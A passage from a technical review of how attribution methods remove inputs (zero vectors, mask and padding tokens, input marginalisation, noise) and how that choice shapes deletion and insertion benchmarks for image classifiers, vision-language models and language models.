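f(x) − f(zeroed) = [f(x) − f(truly removed)] + [f(truly removed) − f(zeroed)].

The first bracket is the effect of the lost information and the second is the artefact. Nobody can observe f(truly removed), so separating the two requires a substitute for it. If zeroing the Pomeranian's face lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.30, while layer masking lowers it to 0.70, the artefact is 0.40 only if layer masking is the right reference. The border in layer masking is a guess about the hidden region, and another reasonable method might give 0.60, which would make the artefact 0.30.

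Retraining provides a weaker comparison than layer masking. Jain and colleagues found that as more squares of an image were blacked out, a ResNet-50 retrained with black squares kept its predictions much longer than the original. The squares hide the same information from both networks, so lost information can't explain all of the original's changes. But the retrained network may have learned to rely on other parts of the photograph. Layer masking avoids this problem because it uses the original weights.

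Balasubramanian and Feizi tried to isolate one part of the artefact, the shape of the mask. In many photographs, they masked each labelled object along its outline and measured accuracy. Then they cut the same mask into quarters, moved each quarter to the opposite corner and measured accuracy again. The rearranged mask no longer has the object's outline and usually uncovers some of the object, so a network that ignores the mask's shape should become much more accurate.

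Layer masking had the lowest accuracy with the intact outline and the highest with the broken mask, as expected if it hides the shape best. For sunglasses and obelisks, black and grey masks gave a much smaller gain, which suggests that the classifier had been recognising these objects from the mask's outline. The test assumes that the filler's colour reduces accuracy equally in both positions. It can also only compare masking methods, since any single method's gain includes the effect of newly visible parts of the object.

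An unfamiliar filler usually lowers the probability of the correct class, which makes the hidden region look more important than it is, while an informative outline raises that probability and makes the region look less important. These two artefacts can cancel, so a moderate leave-one-out score doesn't show that both are small.

### Newer image classifiers

The results above describe particular versions of ResNet-50, an architecture from 2015. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that a ResNet-50 trained on images with grey patches was far more robust to grey masks, so two models with the same architecture can respond differently to the same mask. More recent work partly supports the contrast with transformers. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives examples in which transformers stay correct with tokens dropped while ResNet-50 picks wrong classes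 for the masked image. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) compares a convolutional and a transformer version of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. Both had a baseline accuracy of 34.8%. The transformer was more robust to scattered occlusion, but it also lost accuracy.

Training can matter as much as architecture. *Growing to See* (2026) compares vision transformers of the same final size, some trained at full depth throughout and others that started shallow and gained layers during training. It fills image patches with the average colour, which is zero after normalisation. Of two models that had learned by reconstructing hidden parts of images, the one trained at full depth classified 78.8% of intact photographs correctly, and the one that started shallow classified 79.7%. With half the patches filled, the first kept about 52% of its accuracy,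 or roughly 41% correct, and the second kept about 75%, or roughly 60% correct.

The same paper hides either the labelled object or everything else:

| Model, trained at full depth | Intact | Only the object visible | Object hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by reconstruction | 78.8% | 57.8% | 15.4% |
| DINOv3 | 85.3% | 79.4% | 33.2% |

Filling the whole background with zeros lowered the DINOv3 model's accuracy by only 6 points, including any loss from removing useful background information. This is close to what one would hope to see if zeroed pixels acted simply as missing information. The 33.2% accuracy with the object hidden is harder to interpret, because the model may have recognised the setting or been helped by the outline of the filled region.

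The occluder's colour still matters for some recent models. *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion* (2026) compares black occluders with occluders in colours from the scene, and its results suggest that scene colours help convolutional networks classify the image.

### When the model can say that the picture is black

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in words. Many need an image to run, so experimenters often supply a black one. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) does this for its "no image" condition and blackens the picture before preprocessing, so the filler is black rather than the average colour.

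In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) tested nine open models on 1,000 questions each, replacing the whole image with black or with random noise. Neither image contains an answer, so the correct response is that the question can't be answered. The table shows how often four of the models gave an answer anyway.

| Model | Black image | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40.4% | 9.4% |
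| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.8% | 67.9% |
| Pixtral-12B | 91.0% | 52.3% |

The two fillers remove the same information, yet the rates differ widely, and neither filler always has the higher rate. A simple classifier reading the models' internal states could tell black images from intact ones with at least 99% accuracy, so the models had encoded the difference. In 28.1% of all cases, the black image was detectable in a model's internal states and changed its output probabilities, but the model still gave an invented answer. Earlier versions of the paper reported 75.9% because they counted many refusals as invented answers.

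A refusal such as "the image is completely black" is correct, but it also shows that the model treated the black pixels as image content. The probability of the original answer may collapse because the model has switched to describing the black area, and a leave-one-out score would still attribute the whole change to the hidden region.

Hiding only part of the image can produce the opposite error. *Peek-a-Boo Reasoning* (2025) masks the region that a question asks about and finds that some models keep describing what was there. Token dropping doesn't prevent this. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) drops the tokens of a labelled object before the image reaches the model's vision component, then asks whether the object is present. The table gives the share of "yes" answers on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, for images with and without something that typically appears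 alongside the object, such as a feeder with a bird.

| Model | Object never there | Object's tokens dropped | Black image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 13.5% and 1.8% | 35.3% and 15.1% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.2 | 18.1% and 3.8% | 34.8% and 15.1% | 4.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.8% and 2.7% | 40.0% and 16.4% | 0.0% |

Hosseini and colleagues suggest that the images with dropped tokens are out-of-distribution, which would make them harder. Another possible reason is that the images still hint at the missing object. A photograph that once contained a bird has more bird-like surroundings than one that never did, and the gap may keep the bird's rough outline. Dropping an equally large region from photographs that never contained the object would help separate these explanations. If the "yes" answers rose there too, the gap itself would be at least partly responsible.

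## What language models do with zeroed words

The effect of an odd filler is harder to spot in text than in images, because a film-review classifier has no class like "crossword puzzle" that it could wrongly predict. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, argued that such fillers still inflate the scores of unimportant words, because networks tend to be less confident on out-of-distribution inputs. Their alternative, input marginalisation, did best in their own test but badly in a comparison published a year later. The two studies measured different things, which explains much of the disagreement.

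### Input marginalisation

The method hides one word behind BERT's mask token and uses BERT to estimate how likely each word in its vocabulary is to fill the gap. The experimenter then runs the classifier on the sentence with each candidate in place and averages the outputs:

f(x without word i) = sum over candidates w of P(w | the other words) × f(x with w in place of word i).

This is the averaging that Covert and colleagues favour, with BERT supplying the plausible values. The score is a difference in log-odds, not in probability:

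score of word i = log₂ odds(f(x)) − log₂ odds(f(x without word i)), where odds(p) = p / (1 − p).

In one of the paper's examples, a classifier rated "It's also, clearly, great fun" positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with the padding token lowered this to 0.890, which gives the comma a score of 2.5. BERT assigned "a" and "not" probabilities of 0.009 and 0.002 in that position, and the classifier's outputs with those words were 0.977 and 0.457. If the comma has the remaining probability of 0.989, the average output is 0.978 and the comma's score is only 0.07.

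The averaging takes a lot of computation. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, and even after Kim and colleagues skipped candidates with a probability below 0.00001, an average of 791 remained per position. A 20-token sentence then needs about 15,800 runs, compared with 20 for a fixed filler.

The method was tested on 700 film-review sentences from SST-2, each labelled positive or negative. The highest-scoring tokens were replaced one after another, up to 20% of the sentence, and the scores were compared by the area under the resulting curve, where lower is better. The area was 0.5284 for scores from zeroing, 0.5170 for the unknown token and 0.4972 for marginalisation. Without a random control, it is hard to judge whether the gap of about 0.03 between zeroing and marginalisation is large.

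They also used SST-2's human ratings of single words. Over 500 sentences, words rated neutral had an average score of 0.175 with zeroing and 0.053 with marginalisation. This fits their argument that a fixed filler inflates the scores of unimportant words, but the gap could also arise if marginalisation shrinks all scores, including those of important words. The rankings give their argument some further support, since the ten highest-scoring tokens included 72% of the words with the relevant sentiment under marginalisation and 64% under zeroing. Sentences in this collection have about 20 tokens, so ten random tokens would include roughly half of those words.

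Kim and colleagues use "zero" to mean token number 0, BERT's padding token, so they didn't test a zero vector. Their evidence about zero is also limited because their deletion curve fills the gaps with words drawn from BERT, the same kind of model that marginalisation uses to compute its scores.

### Repeating the test with another filler

In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) suspected that this overlap explained the result. They reran the comparison on BERT classifiers with two versions of the test, one filling the gaps with BERT's suggestions and one cutting the words out. They added leave-one-out scores computed by cutting words out. The second dataset, e-SNLI, asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Lower areas are better.

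| Dataset and test | Marginalisation | Padding token | Unknown token | Cutting out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT fills the gaps | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.505 | 0.507 |
| SST-2, words cut out | 0.473 | 0.437 | 0.446 | 0.424 |
| e-SNLI, BERT fills the gaps | 0.282 | 0.324 | 0.364 | 0.333 |
| e-SNLI, words cut out | 0.391 | 0.280 | 0.374 | 0.251 |

In every row, the method that removes words the same way as the test scores best. Marginalisation drops from first to last when the test cuts words out. The padding token ranks second in all four rows, so it looks much better here than in the original study.

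The same advantage can arise in language models. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* points out that value zeroing, which zeroes the vectors a token passes on during attention, should in theory do best in deletion tests that measure changes in probability, because it measures the effect of zeroing directly. This expectation is most reliable for the first token removed, since single-feature scores often fail to predict the effect of removing several features together.

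Pham and colleagues also identified a weakness in marginalisation itself. If BERT gives the original word a probability of p, the original sentence makes up a share p of the average, so

f(x) − average output = (1 − p) × [f(x) − average output over the other candidates].

In "a good stepping stone", BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.9793. Hiding the word can therefore lower the output by at most 0.0207, even if the classifier relies on it completely. For an output of 0.90, this limits the log-odds score to about 0.28. The limit rises to about 4.5 for a very confident classifier whose output falls from 0.999 to 0.978. Such predictable words are common. BERT's first guess was the missing word 49% of the time on the film reviews and 60% on e-SNLI.

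A score near zero is reasonable if the experimenter wants to know how much information "stepping" added, because "stone" and the rest of the sentence nearly imply it. It can be wrong if the experimenter wants to find the words the classifier used. On the film reviews, the words selected by cutting also overlapped more with human highlights than those selected by marginalisation (0.276 against 0.238, where 1 is a perfect match). However, people highlight the words they find relevant, and a classifier may use others.

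Pham and colleagues doubt that a realistic filler is needed when only one word is missing. Cutting out a single token lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 4.9 points on three datasets, and replacing it with BERT's predictions lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 4.9 points. Removing about half the tokens, as LIME does on average, lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points. If the filler does serious harm, that harm is therefore more likely to show in experiments that remove many words at once.

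### Five ways to remove tokens

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa classifiers, each from a different random start, on SST-2 and on SNLI, the dataset that e-SNLI extends with explanations. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, using five removal methods, and measured how far accuracy fell.

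| Removal | What stands at the removed position | Positions of the other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | A token that no other token can attend to | Unchanged |
| Mask token | The learned embedding for a hidden word | Unchanged |
| Cutting out | Nothing | Later tokens move forward |
| Zero vector | Zeros in place of the token's embedding | Unchanged |
| Marginalisation | Words sampled from a language model | Unchanged |

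Attention masking multiplies the attention weights of hidden tokens by 0 and rescales the other weights so they add up to 1. It is the text equivalent of token dropping for images. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) tests attributions in language models this way, partly because cutting tokens out would require retokenising the text.

The attention mask and the mask token did the least damage. For BERT on SST-2, zero vectors were up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token. For RoBERTa on the same dataset, cutting tokens out was up to 4.72 points worse than attention masking. These are the largest gaps for those models, so a typical gap may be smaller. Marginalisation was often more than 10 points worse than the best method.

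The mask token did well even though Kim and colleagues had left it out of their study because they considered it obviously out-of-distribution for a fine-tuned classifier. BERT and RoBERTa learned the token in pretraining, and that seems to have been enough. The zero vector did worse, which fits the fact that neither pretraining nor fine-tuning normally includes one.

### Why marginalisation did well in one study and badly in the other

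In Kim and colleagues' test, a method does well if it ranks influential words first, even if all its scores are too high or too low. Hase and colleagues removed random tokens and checked whether the classifier still gave the right label. This experiment used no ranking, so a method could rank words well and still do badly.

The amount of missing text also differed. When marginalisation scores a word, BERT can use the rest of the sentence to fill one gap. BERT learned this task on texts with only some of the tokens hidden, and Kim and colleagues stopped their curve at 20% because they expected its suggestions to get worse beyond that. When 80% of the tokens are missing, BERT has to generate most of the review and may fill the gaps with praise or criticism that has no basis in the original.

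Even so, marginalisation lost by a surprisingly large margin. If the word probabilities were exact and the classifier's outputs were true probabilities, marginalisation would give the best possible prediction from the remaining words, so no constant filler could beat it on average. The poor result must therefore come from errors in the models, the small number of samples or the set-up of the comparison.

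According to the supplement to *The Out-of-Distribution Problem*, the team tested four of the methods on ten ablated versions of each text, each with different random tokens missing, and took the majority prediction. Marginalisation was too slow for this, so the team used one version of each text and ten samples of replacement words.

With 80% of the tokens removed, the chance that a particular token survives in at least one of ten versions is

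1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89.

The other four methods could therefore use about 89% of each text across their ten runs, while marginalisation had only 20%. Voting can raise accuracy considerably. If each version independently had a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority of ten would be right about 90% of the time, with ties settled at random. Versions of the same text are not independent, so the real benefit would be smaller, but it could explain some or all of a 10-point gap. The comparison of zero vectors with the mask token isn't affected, because both used ten versions.

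### Whether accuracy shows that an input is in distribution

Hase and colleagues use accuracy on ablated inputs as a proxy for how far out-of-distribution those inputs are. They reason that every method removes the same tokens, so any difference in accuracy must come from what replaces them. This is reasonable for comparing fillers that carry no content, such as the zero vector and the mask token.

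Accuracy is a less reliable test for unusual inputs when a word is replaced with another word. Replacing "smartest" with "dullest" gives "the dullest bonehead comedy of the summer", an ordinary phrase that a classifier should call negative. If the label is still "positive", accuracy falls even though the input is not unusual. Marginalisation can also lose accuracy this way when it uses only a few samples.

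High accuracy doesn't prove that an input is familiar either. By Hase and colleagues' definition, the mask token is out-of-distribution for a fine-tuned classifier, yet it was one of the two best fillers. Accuracy more directly measures robustness, or how well the classifier keeps giving the right answer. It also misses changes in probability that don't change the predicted class. If a filler lowers the predicted probability of the positive class from 0.95 to 0.60 for every positive review, accuracy stays the same, but each review's leave-one-out scores include that 0.35 drop.

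Hase and colleagues also give an argument against unfamiliar fillers that doesn't depend on accuracy. Suppose someone trains BERT to rate the sentiment of single words, then scores each word by replacing it with the mask token. Every ablated input is the same, and because the training data never included it, the model's output for it depends largely on chance factors such as the random starting weights.

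For example, suppose two training runs both give "decent" a 0.60 probability of being positive, but the first gives the mask token 0.80 and the second gives it 0.30. The score of "decent" is then −0.20 in the first model and +0.30 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word. A zero vector would raise the same problem. Hase and colleagues conclude that people expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from data, and that these scores don't meet that expectation. They propose training the classifier on ablated inputs, which almost removed the differences between the fillers they tested.

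### Models that predict the next token

Autoregressive models usually lack a mask token, and researchers have not settled on a substitute. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) replaces the words of a question with the padding token, while *DMDIntel* (2026) uses whitespace characters. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) rejects zeroing because it can produce out-of-distribution inputs, and instead uses a mask token chosen for each model, arguing that this adds no such artefacts. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) advises comparing deletion results only when they use the same removal method.

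An earlier experiment casts doubt on using the mask token in these models. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, studied two versions of Gemma-2b, one fine-tuned for classification and one tuned to follow general instructions. They replaced 10% to 50% of the tokens in film-review sentences and measured how improbable the result was under the model. They counted an input as out-of-distribution if it was more improbable than 99% of the original sentences. The ranges below cover three attribution methods used to select the tokens.

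| Replacement | Fine-tuned model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Words written by an editor model | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |
| Cutting out | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| Attention mask | 0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |
| Mask token | 0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
| Unknown token | 0.6–1.8% | 97.3–99.8% |

The paper labels the attention-mask method "att-zero", but the method sets entries in the attention mask to zero and leaves the embeddings unchanged, so the table includes no zero vectors.

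For the instruction-tuned model, the mask token was almost always out-of-distribution by this measure. But a rare filler token can make a text improbable even if it hardly affects the model's answer. Hiding words also makes the remaining ones harder to predict, so some of the increase may come from lost information. The measure is good evidence that these inputs are unusual, but it doesn't show how much they distort an attribution. The low rates for the fine-tuned model fit the paper's explanation that fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to changes in style.

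The editor in the first row belongs to a different kind of test, called counterfactual generation. It works as follows:

1. An attribution method ranks the tokens behind the classifier's answer.
2. The experimenter hides the top 10% and gives the text to a second language model, the editor, together with the label that the classifier ranked second.
3. The editor fills the gaps with words that suit that label.
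4. If the classifier's answer doesn't change, the experimenter hides another 10%, up to a limit of 50%.

The editor should need fewer tokens when the attributions are better. For the fine-tuned model on film reviews, the editor needed 33% to 37% of the tokens with leave-one-out scores and 44% to 46% with random ones. For the instruction-tuned model, it needed about 41% and 45%. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh describe their leave-one-out method as zeroing out a token, which could mean zeroing its embedding or its attention mask. In either case, the leave-one-out scores were informative, though much less so for the instruction-tuned model. Integrated gradients from a zero vector did no better than random on the fine-tuned model, but used only five steps, well below the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues found necessary.

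The test avoids empty positions, but it measures the effect of replacing a word rather than removing it. The editor receives the target label, so it can replace an unimportant word with "not" and reverse the model's prediction. The change then shows the effect of the new word, and not necessarily that the old word mattered.

### Adding noise instead of removing a word

*Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) adds random noise to one token's embedding at a time instead of removing the token. For each token, it searches for the largest amount of noise that leaves the model's answer unchanged. It then adds the smallest of these amounts to each token in turn, so that no single noisy token should change the answer, and records how much the answer's probability falls.

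The Noiser paper compares its method with nine others on six models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The faithfulness score is the logarithm of the ratio between a method's result and the result for random scores, so 0 means no better than random. Averaged over the models, Noiser scored 1.81 on a set of factual prompts and occlusion scored 0.46. On two other tasks, Noiser scored 5.07 and 5.58, and occlusion scored 3.01 and 3.67.

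The measure randomly masks parts of each embedding in proportion to the attribution, so it also tests the effect of partly damaged embeddings, which may favour Noiser. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues ran a second test that doesn't alter the embeddings. They gave another language model the top-ranked half of the words in each factual prompt and checked whether it could produce the answer. It succeeded for 51% of prompts when occlusion ranked the words and 45% when Noiser did. This test measures whether the words are enough for a different model, so it doesn't show which method better describes the original model.

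Adding noise also measures something different from removal, because a word can matter a great deal even if adding noise to its embedding has little effect. In the earlier example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), a little noise at x = 2 has no effect, while setting x to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. The score may also depend on the embedding's length, because the same noise changes the direction of a short vector more than that of a long one, and normalisation preserves that change in full. Tokens with short embeddings could therefore appear more sensitive than they would if the noise were scaled to each embedding.

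### Zero vectors compared with padding tokens

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) directly compares zero vectors with padding tokens as ways to remove tokens from the input of autoregressive models. Both replacements kept the text's length and attention mask the same. The team tested attribution methods on six models by removing the top-ranked 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens and measuring the fall in the log-probability of the correct next token. The table shows the results on LAMBADA, a set of stories in which the last word depends on the wider context. A larger number means a larger fall, and Fisher Scope is one of the team's own gradient methods.

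| Model | Random tokens, zero | Random tokens, padding | Fisher Scope, zero | Fisher Scope, padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.26 | 0.41 | 1.32 | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.23 | 0.34 | 1.17 | 1.37 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.35 | 0.51 | 1.77 | 2.11 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 0.54 | 1.41 | 1.86 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.42 | 0.63 | 1.67 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.29 | 0.25 | 1.81 | 0.52 |

When the team removed random tokens, zero vectors did less damage than padding in five of the six models, and the same five showed this pattern on a translation task. Zeroing is therefore not always more damaging than padding, despite its poor result with BERT. For Llama, this fits the earlier calculation, in which a zeroed token initially adds no content, whereas normalisation scales a padding embedding up to the usual size. Padding isn't neutral in Qwen either, because its padding token also marks the end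 of a text, so each removed word becomes a sign that the document has ended.

The Gemma results are harder to explain. In the 1B model, zeros did less damage than padding when placed at random positions, but twice as much when placed at the positions that Fisher Scope ranked highest. An experimenter therefore can't correct for the choice of filler by subtracting a fixed amount. The choice also affected how well the test separated attribution methods. On this model and task, the five methods scored between 0.69 and 1.67 with zeros, but all scored 0.80 or 0.81 with padding.

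Liu and colleagues also examined what happens when every embedding is close to zero, as at the start of the integrated gradients path. With the embeddings at about 1% of their normal size, the gradients were large and concentrated on the first few tokens, whatever those tokens were. They attribute this to attention sinks, early positions that attract attention regardless of their content. This is a problem for an all-zero baseline, but the experiment doesn't show that zeroing one word has the same effect.

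None of these studies compares zero vectors with attention masking or cutting tokens out, so the ranking that Hase and colleagues found for BERT and RoBERTa remains untested in autoregressive models. Some researchers still use zero vectors in these models, with randomly chosen tokens as a control. *XU-RS* (2026) zeroes tokens in SmolLM3 and a Llama model and measures the change in width, the size of the range of probabilities the model allows for its answer. It then subtracts the average absolute change for 20 randomly drawn tokens from the absolute change for the top-ranked token.

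Subtracting this control can remove an artefact that is the same at every position, but taking absolute values first can give the wrong result. Suppose zeroing any token widens the range by 0.10. If losing the top-ranked word widens it by another 0.30, the total change is 0.40, and subtracting the control leaves the correct effect, 0.30. If losing the word instead narrows the range by 0.30, the total change is −0.20. Its absolute value is 0.20, so subtracting the control leaves only 0.10. Subtracting the signed values would give the correct effect, −0.30.

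## How zeroing affects comparisons between attribution methods

Researchers often use deletion and insertion curves to decide which attribution method describes a model best. Both curves need a baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine which method scores best. This happens even in a linear model with two features, where unusual inputs can't cause erratic predictions.

### A linear example

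With a = 0.4 and b = 0.9, the model f = 3a + b outputs 1.2 + 0.9 = 2.1.

| Baseline | Output without a | Score of a | Output without b | Score of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | −0.3 | 1.7 | 0.4 |

Input *a* looks more important than *b* with a zero baseline but less important with a baseline of 0.5, because replacing *a* then raises it from 0.4 to 0.5 and increases the output.

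Suppose one attribution method ranks a first and another ranks b first. After each method's top-ranked input is set to zero, the deletion curve is at 0.9 for the first method and 1.2 for the second, so the first scores better. Replacing the input with 0.5 instead gives 2.4 and 1.7, so the second scores better. Insertion ranks the methods the same way as deletion for each baseline. Starting with both inputs at zero, restoring a raises the output to 1.2, while restoring b raises it only to 0.9. Starting with both at 0.5, where the output is 2.0, restoring a lowers it to 1.7 and restoring b raises it to 2.4. The deletion and insertion curves can therefore agree even when the result depends on the baseline.

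Neither ranking is wrong. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that which of two explanations is correct usually depends on which set of axioms one prefers. Here, the choice is between measuring change from 0 and from 0.5.

### Which methods a zero baseline favours

In any linear model, replacing feature i lowers the output by

wᵢ × (xᵢ − baselineᵢ),

where wᵢ is the feature's weight. The deletion curve falls fastest if the experimenter removes features in descending order of this product. With a zero baseline, the product is wᵢxᵢ.

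In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues show that gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all produce this order in a linear model. Occlusion measures wᵢxᵢ directly. Gradient × input multiplies the weight by the input, and integrated gradients does the same because the gradient is constant along its path. The RISE score is half of wᵢxᵢ plus a constant shared by all features, so the order is the same. Saliency, here the gradient itself, ranks features by wᵢ alone and can score worse. If a were 0.2 in the example, saliency would still rank a first, even though zeroing a would lower the output by 0.6 and zeroing b would lower it by 0.9.

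Integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE also use zero, and the result of the comparison depends on this match with the test. An occlusion method with a baseline of 0.5 would score best on a test that sets removed pixels to 0.5. Pham and colleagues found the same advantage in BERT, where the method that removed words in the same way as the test scored best.

Picard and colleagues also make a sign error when they state that saliency gives the best order for a test that adds noise drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Such noise averages 0.5, so adding it to feature i changes the output by 0.5wᵢ on average, and the curve stays lowest if the experimenter starts with the features that have the smallest weights. In the example, noise on a raises the average output from 2.1 to 3.6, while noise on b raises it to 2.6, so saliency gives the worst order by putting a first. The statement would hold for noise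 between −1 and 0, and noise that averages zero would leave every order tied.

The appendix on their experiments describes the uniform noise differently, as replacing the pixels instead of being added to them. On average, this is equivalent to a constant baseline of 0.5, and saliency isn't generally the best method for that baseline either. The broader conclusion holds, since the best order under noise differs from the best order under zeros. But the proof gives no reason to expect uniform noise to favour saliency.

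### Unstable rankings on image classifiers

Picard and colleagues then compared more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and eleven baselines. The baselines included zero, the average and median colours, random colours, noise, shuffled pixels and images with scrambled spatial frequencies. The deletion ranking changed greatly between baselines. It was just as unstable on a vision transformer tested with nine baselines.

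Insertion rankings were much more stable than deletion rankings on the ResNet-50, but only slightly more stable on the transformer, where they depended much more on the baseline. To check whether this stability was a good sign, the team measured how far out-of-distribution each partly restored image was, using the distance from the network's internal representation of it to that of the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from images that were far out-of-distribution, while about 80% of the deletion score came from images still fairly close to the training data. The team suggests that insertion, which starts from pure filler, mainly rewards methods that bring the image back close to the training data in few steps, whatever the filler.

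That would explain the stability, but the methods may not differ where most of the area lies. Two insertion curves could share most of their area and separate only in the last steps, when the image is nearly complete. Plotting the gap between two methods at each step would show where they differ.

In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) combined five fillers, four numbers of image regions (from 25 to 5,000) and two differently trained ResNet-50s into 40 set-ups, using 100 photographs. Removing the most important regions first produced 17 different rankings of the attribution methods, and removing the least important first produced 23. Removing the least important regions first creates the same images as an insertion curve, in reverse order, so insertion did not give stable rankings here. Some of the variation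 came from the size of the regions and the choice of model rather than the filler.

A researcher could exploit such instability. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, give an example with handwritten digits, where a lower area under the deletion curve is better:

| Method | Filled with uniform noise | Filled by blurring |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
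| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

Changing the filler moved LRP from last place to first. The team then searched 18 combinations of filler, step size and normalisation for settings that would favour a chosen method. On a set of small chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods rank first. On ImageNet, saliency ranked first whichever method they tried to favour. They didn't test zero as a filler, which they consider unsuitable for images with a black background because the replacement may not change the output.

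One proposal is to rank the methods under every reasonable setting and average the ranks, though someone has to decide which settings are reasonable. On a scale where 0 is best, LRP averaged 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and saliency 0.41. The ranks varied so much between settings, with standard deviations of 0.14 to 0.31, that the gap between LRP and KernelSHAP means little.

Blücher and colleagues propose a different measure, symmetric relevance gain:

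symmetric relevance gain = area with least important removed first − area with most important removed first.

In the earlier study, the measure reduced the number of different rankings across 40 set-ups to seven, and the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring, low-ranked methods. But when Picard and colleagues tried the measure with ten baselines and twelve methods, it was as unstable as deletion and insertion. They suspect the earlier study lacked fillers that remove a lot of information.

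### When the method and the test use the same filler

The baseline can strongly affect scores without erasing large differences between methods. Blücher and colleagues computed Shapley values with several fillers and tested them with a simple inpainting algorithm, which fills a region from the surrounding pixels. Shapley values computed with the same algorithm had a symmetric relevance gain of 0.47. Those computed with the average colour, which is zero after the usual normalisation, scored 0.40. The mismatch lowered the score by 0.07, but 0.40 was still higher than the scores of LRP (0.35) and every other method they tested. In such a test, the filler could easily account for a lead of 0.02, but probably not for one of 0.2.

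Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, warn against testing every method with a filler that none of them uses, though this may seem fairest, because an attribution's baseline is needed to interpret it. If integrated gradients explains how a photograph differs from a black image, a test with blurred patches checks a different comparison. When two methods have different baselines, no single filler can match both, but the experimenter can run the test with each baseline in turn. If one method wins both times, the evidence for it is stronger.

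Some attribution methods build in the test used to evaluate them. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains an attribution method on deletion and insertion scores, so the method depends on the filler used to compute those scores. A high score with that filler is therefore expected, and a test with another filler is more informative.

### Removing information without leaving the distribution

Picard and colleagues argue that a good baseline should remove information and keep the image in distribution. They measured removal by how far the logits shrink as filler replaces the photograph, and used the same nearest-neighbour distance as before to measure how far the images moved out of distribution. Among existing baselines, those that removed more information also pushed the images further out of distribution. Their ResNet-50 also confidently assigned most images made only of filler to particular classes,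 when it should have given every class nearly the same logit.

Realistic inpainting doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful attribution ranks the snow first, so the deletion test removes the snow, and the inpainting model paints it back in. The classifier's output hardly changes, so the faithful attribution gets a poor score.

The team therefore designed a filler that depends on the model but not on the photograph. They use feature visualisation, a technique that adjusts an image until a network responds in a chosen way:

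1. Take the average strength of each spatial frequency in the training images and keep it fixed, so that the result has the overall texture of a natural image.
2. Shift the frequencies relative to one another until the activations in the network's second-to-last layer are as close to zero as possible.
3. Use the resulting image as the filler for every photograph given to that network.

The zeros are now inside the network instead of in the pixels. If the optimisation fully succeeds, only the last layer's biases contribute to the logits.

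This filler achieved a better trade-off than the existing ones, but its design helps it score well on both measures. Near-zero activations keep the logits small and limit the distance to the training image with the weakest activations. The filler was also optimised as a whole image, while a deletion test pastes pieces of it into a photograph, where they can create edges and combine with what remains. The all-zero input raised the same difficulty, since an input that is neutral as a whole may have parts that aren't. The better trade-off also doesn't show that deletion tests using this filler rank attribution methods more accurately.

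### Random controls and win rates in language models

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compare each attribution with random choices of words. The framework, from March 2026, works as follows:

1. Keep the 20% of tokens with the highest attributions and remove the rest.
2. Calculate how much of the prediction survives: (output with the kept tokens − output for an empty text) / (output for the full text − output for an empty text).
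3. Repeat this with 50 random sets of the same size.
4. Report the win rate, the percentage of random sets that the attribution beats.

In their example, a model rates "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" positive with a probability of 0.78. The probability is 0.50 for an empty text and 0.72 when only "gorgeous" and "seductive" are kept, so the surviving share is (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79. If this share is higher than those of 46 of the 50 random sets, the win rate is 92%. For a single text, that is still weak evidence, because the chance that a random set would do at least as well (the p-value) is (1 + 4) / (50 + 1) = 0.098 by their formula. They used 500 texts per dataset.

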